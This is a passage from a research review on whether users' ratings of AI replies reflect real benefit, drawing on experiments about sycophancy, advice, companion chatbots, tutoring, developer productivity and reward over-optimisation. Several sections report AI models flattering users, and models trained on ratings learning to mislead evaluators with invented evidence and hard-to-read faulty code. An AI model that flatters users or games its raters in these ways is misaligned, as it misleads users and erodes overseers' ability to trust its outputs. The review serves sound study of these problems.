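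Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the three best-known experiments on this, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They put 2,405 Americans in the position of the user and registered their analysis plans in advance. Before the experiments, they tested 11 AI models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

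In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts, adapted from posts where the forum had ruled against the poster but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. They didn't know about the ruling. Each participant read one reply, which either endorsed their actions in the scenario or agreed with the forum. They then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict and rated the reply, how right they felt they were and how willing they were to make amends.

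In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved of them. The live chats resemble ordinary use more closely than the vignettes do, but they gave the researchers less control because every conversation was different. In the vignettes, everyone with the same conflict and condition read the same text.

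The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in each experiment, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Vignettes, with tone varied | Vignettes, with source varied | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of response quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

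Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher. In the live chat and in the vignettes that varied tone, they were also about 13% more inclined to return to the AI. Across the three experiments, their belief that they were in the right rose by 25% to 62%, and their willingness to apologise or otherwise make amends fell by 10% to 28%. These last two effects were smallest in the live chat, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own conflicts than about imaginary ones.

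The first vignette experiment also varied tone. Half of the replies were warm, informal and personal, and half were neutral and machine-like. Tone had no significant effect on whether participants felt in the right, whether they wanted to make amends, or how they rated the quality of the reply. Taking the user's side had an effect in either tone. This is evidence against the idea that people simply reward a friendly manner, at least when they ask for advice about a conflict. Making a chatbot sound colder therefore probably wouldn't fix sycophancy.

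In the second vignette experiment, every reply came from an AI, but the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written it. Those participants rated its quality 0.64 points higher. The wording was identical, so the difference must come from what participants believed about the author. Sycophancy had a larger effect in this experiment, raising ratings by 0.90 points. The label had no significant effect on whether participants felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends.

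Labels had a narrower effect in Shekar and colleagues' medical study. Participants trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed a doctor had written them, but the label didn't increase trust in inaccurate answers. Raters in both studies may have reasonably treated the source as a clue to quality. Like other expectations, beliefs about the source should affect ratings of single answers more than comparisons between answers.

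The table shows what participants intended to do, but nobody checked whether they later apologised to anyone. The messages they wrote are the closest measure of their behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of the messages written after a non-sycophantic reply contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. All the participants were Americans who spoke fluent English, and people in other countries may react differently to criticism from a chatbot.

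### How much agreement people want

Cheng and colleagues found that participants liked AI replies that took their side better than replies that took the other side. The experiments had no neutral condition, so the results can't separate a reward for agreeing with the user from a penalty for criticising them. The researchers also found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as quiet approval. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the result less exactly, reporting that people like what such chatbots say.

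Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested more than two levels of agreement by giving GPT-5.4-mini four personas. One had no special instructions. An "objective" persona had to put accuracy above agreement while remaining respectful. The other two were sycophantic, one mildly agreeable and the other extremely agreeable. Each of 200 participants discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one persona. The ratings below are averages on a five-point scale.

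| Rating | Objective | No special instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.76 | 4.41 |
| Trust | 3.73 | 4.26 |

Participants also gave the objective persona lower ratings for respect and satisfaction than either of the sycophantic ones. But the sycophantic personas did not do significantly better on any of these ratings than the model without instructions, which was already quite agreeable. On one test with two possible answers, that model agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective persona and 90% for the most sycophantic one. Making the model less agreeable than usual lowered its ratings considerably.

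The objective persona also argued more, so participants may have disliked its manner rather than its lack of agreement. Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the two. Cheng and colleagues found no effect of tone, which is some evidence that manner isn't the whole explanation, but a machine-like tone isn't the same as a habit of pointing out flaws in someone's reasoning.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, found a similar result for politics. In three experiments, 3,285 people talked to chatbots about gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare. Participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. They also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both kinds to take a particular side. Users' ratings of an answer's fairness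 may therefore reflect whether they agreed with it.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how the third experiment separated validation from one-sided facts, which usually go together. Some chatbots presented facts for or against the participant's view, while others only validated or disagreed with the participant. Validation made the chats enjoyable, while one-sided facts made people's attitudes more extreme. If the same holds elsewhere, a developer could remove some of the validation and see ratings fall, yet leave in place the one-sided facts, which are the more misleading part of the conversation.

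A choice between chatbots is closer to a preference rating. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Since people could also choose the neutral chatbot, a dislike of criticism can't be the only reason for this result.

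People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many of them seem to have known that they were choosing it for the conversation rather than the advice. The sycophantic chatbot would win if users were asked which answer they preferred, but a question about usefulness might have produced a closer result.

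At least one large experiment found a small penalty for flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included sharing money with a stranger, investing in a fund and estimating a tax bill. Many of the decisions had real money at stake. Participants said which way they were leaning and then, for most of the decisions, chatted for about three minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. In half of the chats, the researchers told the chatbot to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. This raised the share of its arguments that supported the participant's leaning from 62% to 77%.

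Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference was only marginally significant. These effects are tiny, and using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o had a larger one, raising ratings by 0.18 points for usefulness and 0.12 for enjoyment. In this setting, a developer who wanted better ratings would have done better to improve the model than to make it more sycophantic.

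Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set sycophancy near the level users like best. This would reconcile most of the results. Ratings rise as a chatbot moves from contradicting people to being as agreeable as an ordinary commercial model, then level off or fall slightly. The sycophantic chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live chat was about as agreeable as commercial models, so that study covers only the range where ratings rise. Conlon and Schwardmann started at a typical commercial level and increased sycophancy from there.

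The subject of the conversation probably matters too. Most people have little pride at stake in a tax estimate, and they lose money if they get it wrong. They have more pride at stake in a quarrel with a friend, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery could have stronger effects where someone's identity or self-image is involved. They also object that Cheng and colleagues had no comparison group of people who made up their minds without AI. That is a fair objection to any claim that chatbots leave people less willing to apologise than they would have been on their own, but it doesn't affect the result about ratings, because a group that didn't use a chatbot would have had no responses to rate.

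### Whether the higher ratings were mistaken

Random assignment makes these experiments much better evidence of cause than the correlations from medicine or product reviews. People who got sycophantic replies differed from the others only by chance, so differences in question difficulty or mood can't explain their higher ratings. But the higher ratings are a mistake only if the sycophantic replies weren't better, and random assignment doesn't show whether they were.

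In the vignettes, the forum's ruling serves as the correct answer. If the forum was right, participants gave higher quality ratings to the worse advice, but someone who thinks the forum is too harsh could argue that they recognised the better advice. Cheng and colleagues also chose posts where GPT-4o had disagreed with the forum, and these may be the more debatable ones.

The live chat experiment lacks even that standard for judging which answers were right. In the 2025 version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues say they deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts so that people's views had room to change. Some participants must have been largely in the right, but the non-sycophantic chatbot disapproved of their actions anyway, so they had good reason to rate it lower. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of sycophancy is hard to check against any external truth.

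Participants may still have overrated the sycophantic replies. In an exploratory analysis, these replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Advice about a quarrel is usually worse when it ignores one side, whoever was in the right. Participants also often described the sycophantic chatbots as objective, fair or honest, even when the chatbots were only repeating the participant's own view. These descriptions suggest that participants were rating the replies as judgements of the quarrel. If they had wanted only comfort and rated the replies on that, the high ratings would have been a fair measure of how well the replies gave them what they wanted.

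A better test would vary agreement and correctness separately. Some users would be told they were right and others that they were wrong, both when they were right and when they weren't. Researchers could then measure how much lower users rate a correct answer when it contradicts them. Naveed and Fain did part of this. In an automated test where the user kept insisting on wrong answers to factual questions, their objective persona finished with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the model without instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic persona. But their ratings come from discussions of policies that have no correct answer, so participants never had to choose between a true answer and a false one.

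Naveed and Fain's second study had a clearer measure of quality. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the four personas. An AI grader that wasn't given the persona scored the emails from 0 to 5. Revision raised the scores by about 0.3 points on average, and the final scores didn't differ significantly between personas. The agreeable feedback seems to have done little harm, perhaps because the emails were easy to write. Differences in satisfaction in the policy discussions would have been a poor guide to which persona gave the most useful writing feedback.

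Conlon and Schwardmann come closest to measuring ratings and quality in the same conversations, because some of the decisions they gave participants had correct answers. On those decisions, chatting with the ordinary version reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. The more sycophantic version reduced errors by less, although the difference between the two versions wasn't always statistically significant. Across all 30 decisions, participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful, consistent with the difference in errors, but it left them more certain that they had made the best decision. A developer who chose between the versions by participants' certainty instead of their usefulness ratings would therefore have kept the one that seems to have helped less.

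## Studies that compare ratings with what later happened to the user

Most of the experiments on agreement ended within minutes of the conversation, so Cheng and colleagues could record only whether people intended to make amends. To find out how an AI system affects someone's later interests, researchers have to follow up after days or weeks, or test the person on something that doesn't depend on their opinion of the AI, as a few trials have done.

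### Advice about health, careers and relationships

For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

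By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, since the chatbot gave tips about hobbies too. On average, the two groups gave similar answers to the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Their wellbeing was also similar on a combined score from ten questionnaires, with an estimated difference of −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), where 1 is roughly a standard deviation.

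The paper stresses that people follow AI advice readily but get no lasting benefit compared with a chat about hobbies. The ratings were not wrong here, though, because people's own view of whether the advice had helped agreed with the questionnaires, and neither showed more benefit from the conversations about problems.

An immediate measure would have been more misleading. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on wellbeing than the hobby group, perhaps because thinking about a problem is unpleasant. This difference had disappeared by the follow-up, so a developer who judged the advice by users' mood at the end of the conversation would have marked it down for a temporary effect.

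In one comparison, users gave higher ratings to the chatbot version that was better for their wellbeing. Half of the people who discussed a problem used a version that could see information they had given about themselves. This group followed the chatbot's advice slightly more often than the other half (77.7% against 73.6%), and those who followed it gave slightly higher ratings of how much it had helped. The group's wellbeing at follow-up was also 0.05 higher, which is a very small gain, but the comparison was randomised.

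People who followed advice also improved more than people who didn't, and they rated how much it had helped them about one point higher on a five-point scale. But people chose whether to follow the advice, and someone who is ready to make a change may both take it and feel better for other reasons. The difference may therefore not be stronger evidence that satisfied users do better. The question about how much the advice helped also assumes that the person followed it, so it's unclear what a low rating means from someone who didn't.

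Every group talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether both kinds of conversation helped or neither did. Wellbeing is also a demanding test of a single conversation, because a person can get excellent advice about a job application and be no happier three weeks later. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful answers before participants saw them, so the same model might have produced worse results without the filter.

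### Liking a companion and wanting more of it

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed people for longer, asking 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to make versions that were more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and showed interest in getting to know the user. The least relationship-seeking ones were cold and formal.

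After each conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was. Before and after the month, they answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Measure | When | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | After each conversation | +7.4 points |
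| Likeable | After each conversation | +5.4 points |
| Helpful | After each conversation | +0.2 points, not significant |
| Sadness when conversations ended | Weekly | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | End of the month | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | End of the month | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | End of the month | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

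People found the relationship-seeking versions more appealing but were no healthier for using them. The trial was large enough that its 95% intervals exclude a benefit of more than 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health or 0.10 for social health. People also did not rate these versions as more helpful, so helpfulness ratings would have given a developer a better idea of the later effect than likeability ratings.

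The same happened with the subject of the conversation. The researchers assigned some people to discuss emotional and personal matters and others to discuss politics. At the first session, people rated the emotional conversations 3.9 points more likeable than the political ones, but over the whole month they rated the emotional ones 4.3 points less helpful. The people who had emotional conversations also ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. The emotional conversations may not have done any harm, since the people who had them ended with about the same emotional health as a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, though the researchers hadn't randomised that comparison.

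Ratings from the first session did not reliably predict even how much people would like the chatbot later. In that session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher for engagement than the colder ones. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to like the relationship-seeking versions less and the colder ones more. A developer who collected only first-session ratings would have overestimated the later lead nearly threefold.

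Participants became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot. Using a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it, Kirk and colleagues found that about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that this happened to one extra person for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. However, most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may have been an ordinary reaction to something ending rather than a sign of dependence.

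Participants liked moderately relationship-seeking versions best. On a scale where 1 is the warmest version, ratings peaked at 0.5, and the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28. A company that followed these ratings would therefore have had a reason to make its models warmer, even though there was no sign that users would benefit.

Companion apps may have larger effects over a longer period. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the characters predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because these users spent less time with people. But users chose how much to use the app, and someone whose social life is getting worse may use it more. Only 439 people (37%) answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully replace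 the missing answers.

People's ratings of an assistant can also change as they keep using it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some versions of the chatbot used personal information, but repeated use affected how competent and useful participants found it, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. A new user and a regular user may therefore rate equally good answers differently.

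Sometimes a user's later messages show that an answer turned out badly. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which people regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted for them. One wrote, "I should have listened to my own intuition". These cases show that people can change their minds about help they had accepted. They don't show how often this happens, because people whose messages went well have little reason to come back and report it.

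### Better practice, worse tests

Education offers a clearer outcome than wellbeing because a test can measure what students know. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in mathematics classes. One group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and another with GPT Tutor, which had instructions designed to protect learning. A third group had no AI.

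The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that GPT Base raised students' scores on practice problems by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had the AI. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm. Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch", getting through the practice problems without learning to solve them.

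A student who gets far more practice problems right than usual has an obvious reason to be pleased with the tutor. Students would probably base much of a satisfaction rating on their practice scores, though the two are different measures. In the Harvard physics experiment, students' feeling of learning was misleading in a similar way.

A school that relied on practice scores would still have correctly chosen GPT Tutor over GPT Base. The scores would have misled it only when comparing GPT Base with no AI. An immediate measure can rank two AI systems correctly but give a false idea of whether either is worth using. Preference ratings have the same weakness because they only compare one answer with another.

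### How much time developers think AI saves

Programmers can't easily tell whether AI has saved them time, because they don't normally do the same task twice. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The researchers paid 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For most tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.

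Beforehand, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, an exit survey asked how much AI had served to "decrease or increase the time it took you to complete the issues". Developers entered 2 if it had made them twice as fast and 0.5 if it had made them twice as slow. On average, they thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with it.

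The developers recorded their own times for each task, and most also recorded their screens. The comparison is therefore between their records of each task and their overall impression at the end.

The slowdown itself is uncertain. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed the same data and found that the result depends on how one summarises it. The data support both METR's figure of 19% slower and a 24% increase in total hours. With a method better suited to a sample of 16 people, the interval just includes zero. But even if AI made no difference to their speed, developers who believed it had saved them a fifth of their time were wrong. In a post about how it communicates research, METR (2025) says it considered people's poor estimates a much more robust finding than the slowdown.

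People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, developers who used an AI tool to write a simple web server finished 56% faster than those who didn't. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that the developers estimated their own gain at only about 35%.

These developers were not rating responses. Someone can reasonably like a tool that makes work less tiring even if the work takes longer, and a useful piece of code may deserve a thumbs-up even if the whole task would have gone faster without AI. The mistake would matter for ratings if developers rated answers by how much time they thought they had saved.

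METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In the table, a minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

| Trial and developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

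METR (2026) warns that the later figures probably understate the savings. Many developers didn't want to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

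So the trial left out many of the people who liked AI most, and many of the tasks they most wanted it for. It may therefore have missed the cases in which their satisfaction was best justified. We also can't tell from it whether these people were as mistaken about where AI helped as the developers in the first trial.

Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median answers were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording, when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become. METR had expected this, because AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for a small dataset. A user could be right that an assistant saved hours on the dashboard and still have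 gained little from it.

METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial. Knowing about it may have made their answers more accurate or only more cautious.

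Output data from companies is also inconclusive. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's use of these tools, reviews earlier research which found that developers who accept more AI suggestions generally say they feel more productive and satisfied. But in workplace experiments that gave AI to randomly chosen developers, the number of code changes their teams accepted sometimes rose and sometimes didn't change significantly.

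A more recent design avoids the problem of people being reluctant to work without AI by giving everyone an AI model and the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This pilot had only one task, but it suggests that findings about an older model can quickly go out of date. Researchers could also easily ask participants to rate their model, and then check whether the model that helped more gets higher ratings.

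### Connecting a person's rating to their outcome

Researchers who measure outcomes often don't collect ratings of individual answers. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, a wellbeing app, with outcomes measured after two, four and six weeks. It treats frequent use as a sign of the app's appeal, since people used it on 3.49 days a week on average when they had to use it on only two. But the standard deviation was 3.46 days, almost the largest possible for a seven-day week. If that figure is right, about half the participants used the app nearly every day and the rest hardly at all, so the average is weak evidence of how a typical user felt. In *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot, participants reported their emotions every week but filled in a feedback form only at the end.

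Luettgau and colleagues collected detailed ratings straight after the conversation, including how valuable, concrete and safe the advice seemed. None of those three ratings predicted whether people later followed the advice. The best predictor was whether they said they intended to, and people were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them. All these answers were analysed together, so perceived value may still have mattered by making people intend to act. Even so, developers could learn something from asking users what they plan to do next that they wouldn't learn from asking about quality.

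A developer could use such data to learn whether the higher-rated version of a model is better for users, or whether a high rating from a particular person means that the answer helped that person. The first question requires assigning versions at random, as Kirk and colleagues did. Random assignment doesn't settle the second, because cheerful people may give high ratings and also report good outcomes whatever the chatbot tells them. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking each person to rate several answers and then checking which answers worked out. That might take a week for a refund or a recipe, but it could take years for career advice, and by then the company would have replaced the model.

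## Experiments that train models on ratings

Researchers train a model on ratings, or on a reward model's predictions of them, and measure quality separately. If pleasing people is easier than improving answers, ratings should rise while quality stalls or falls. Some experiments found this, and others found that both improved. The results depend mainly on how strongly the researchers optimized for ratings, how well the raters could check the answers, and what else the researchers rewarded.

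### Training too hard on one reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a developer optimises harder for one reward model's score. Buying enough comparisons from people would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a large reward model and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They used this model to compare pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models (the proxies) on those comparisons, and then optimised a language model for a proxy's score.

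They did this in two ways. With best-of-n, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With reinforcement learning, the developer changes the model itself. Both times the proxy score kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. The fall is called reward over-optimisation. Two formulas fit the gold reward well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

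Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward. The distance d measures how far the responses have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. α sets how quickly the gains come, and β sets how quickly they shrink. With best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

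For best-of-n, d depends only on n, so the shape of the curve is easy to see. The table uses made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Responses to choose from | Distance d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 32 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, choosing from 60,000 responses is hardly better than choosing from four. Gao and colleagues chose the real formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

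Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised gold rewards and reduced over-optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The fall in the gold reward suggests that the proxy made larger or more systematic errors on the unusual responses that heavy optimisation finds. If the proxy's score were just the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward would still have risen, though more slowly than the proxy's score, because some of the optimisation would have gone into selecting responses that scored well by luck.

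The gold reward was itself a model of human preferences, so the experiment shows that training can favor responses raters would not, but it doesn't test whether the raters are right. If raters overrate flattery, the gold reward will too, and a more flattering model would score as an improvement in this kind of experiment.

Over-optimisation also occurs when developers train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, as many now do, instead of training a separate reward model first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Models often raise their scores by writing longer responses, but correcting for length didn't prevent the fall in quality and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws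 for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a developer with a given number of comparisons should let training go.

Training on ratings improves a model up to the peak of the curve, because the model learns to give raters more of what they want. For example, training on annotators' choices helped OpenAI turn GPT-3, which mostly continued the user's text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. InstructGPT's responses fit users' requests better, and ratings are better suited to measuring fit than other aspects of quality.

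### Whether preference data favour flattery

If raters prefer agreement to accuracy, stopping training before quality declines won't help, because the reward will favour flattery from the start. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided much of the early evidence for this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy across four kinds of writing task in all five AI assistants they tested, whose developers had used human feedback. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic response over a correct one, and selecting responses by a reward model's score sometimes produced less truthful answers.

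Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that, in the tests with people, the researchers behind this evidence had explicitly told the model to deceive its readers. Those tests show that people can fall for well-written flattery, but they aren't a good guide to how often people prefer it in ordinary answers.

A preference for agreement is also harmless when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore revisited the question in three datasets of human choices, using an AI grader that accounts for whether the user's claim deserves agreement. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed more with the user than the alternative did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

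| Claims in the conversation | HH-RLHF (crowd workers) | Chatbot Arena (site visitors) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Most often, the two responses agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak, and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Their conclusion fits two of the datasets but not Chatbot Arena, whose visitors favoured agreement more for invalid moral and interpersonal claims than for valid factual ones. Cheng and colleagues found the same preference when people asked for advice about quarrels.

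The differences between datasets also mean that "human preferences" is too broad an explanation for sycophancy. Visitors to Chatbot Arena wrote their own questions and chose the answers they liked. Crowd workers for HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, only imagined that they had written the requests. Annotators for Community Alignment took part in a project about differing values, which may have made them think harder about what makes a good answer. A developer could therefore make training data more or less sycophantic by changing who judges the same responses and how.

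A small average preference can also hide strong preferences in opposite directions. Shapira and colleagues split their prompts into two groups, according to whether a reward model gave higher average scores to answers that endorsed the user's mistake or to answers that corrected it. When they used best-of-n, the answers became more sycophantic in the first group as n grew, and less sycophantic in the second. So the same reward model can make a chatbot better at correcting some users and worse at correcting others.

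Anthropic tested one of its own reward models in a similar way. In their 2026 study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations in which a reply could be "disempowering", meaning that it could distort the user's beliefs or take over a decision about their values. They kept the 360 most likely to lead to such replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. A standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, then chose among up to 32 of them. Giving it more replies to choose from did not clearly raise or lower the share of disempowering replies.

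This is evidence against the idea that training on preferences always pushes a model towards whatever flatters or captures its users. It is less reassuring about whether the standard reward model protects users, because that model didn't favour less disempowering replies even though they were often available. A comparison reward model that always avoided disempowerment could find them. The test also used synthetic prompts and only light optimisation compared with Gao and colleagues, who used up to 60,000 responses.

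### When raters can't check the answers

Wen and colleagues tested how people judge difficult answers under time pressure. In the first task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two possible answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

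The researchers had people judge the model's work before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on choices from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

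| Result | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of answers people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of judgements that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that people approved, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

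After training, people approved more of the model's answers, but the share that were correct barely increased. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators judged answers less accurately than if they had guessed at random. The trained model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and with arguments that didn't contradict themselves. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that an evaluator wrote.

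*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, found that the reading experiment's code cut off the passages so early that the model lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models didn't see the passages at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. Wen's team told the three researchers that the missing information was deliberate, since human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. But those judges had other help in working out which argument was correct.

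Chandna and colleagues then reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. This is some of the best evidence that training on preferences can make answers more correct. The reward model was trained on the choices of ordinary visitors to a website, not to answer questions about these passages, but it still rewarded better answers when given the full passages.

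Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with people, the task-specific version or the programming experiment. In the original study, the human evaluators did have the passages, and they still approved many more wrong answers after training. The study is therefore still good evidence that training can produce arguments that fool people who are short of time, but poor evidence that ordinary training will do so, because a developer would normally let the model read the text it has to answer questions about. The programming result may be more reliable, since the code cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions, but a strict limit on program length may also have made the programs harder to read.

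Sometimes the user can't check an answer until they have acted on it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see the details of three products, such as televisions, while the customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and couldn't see whether the products met it. The researchers measured the customer's "true utility" as follows:

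- Buying nothing scored 0.
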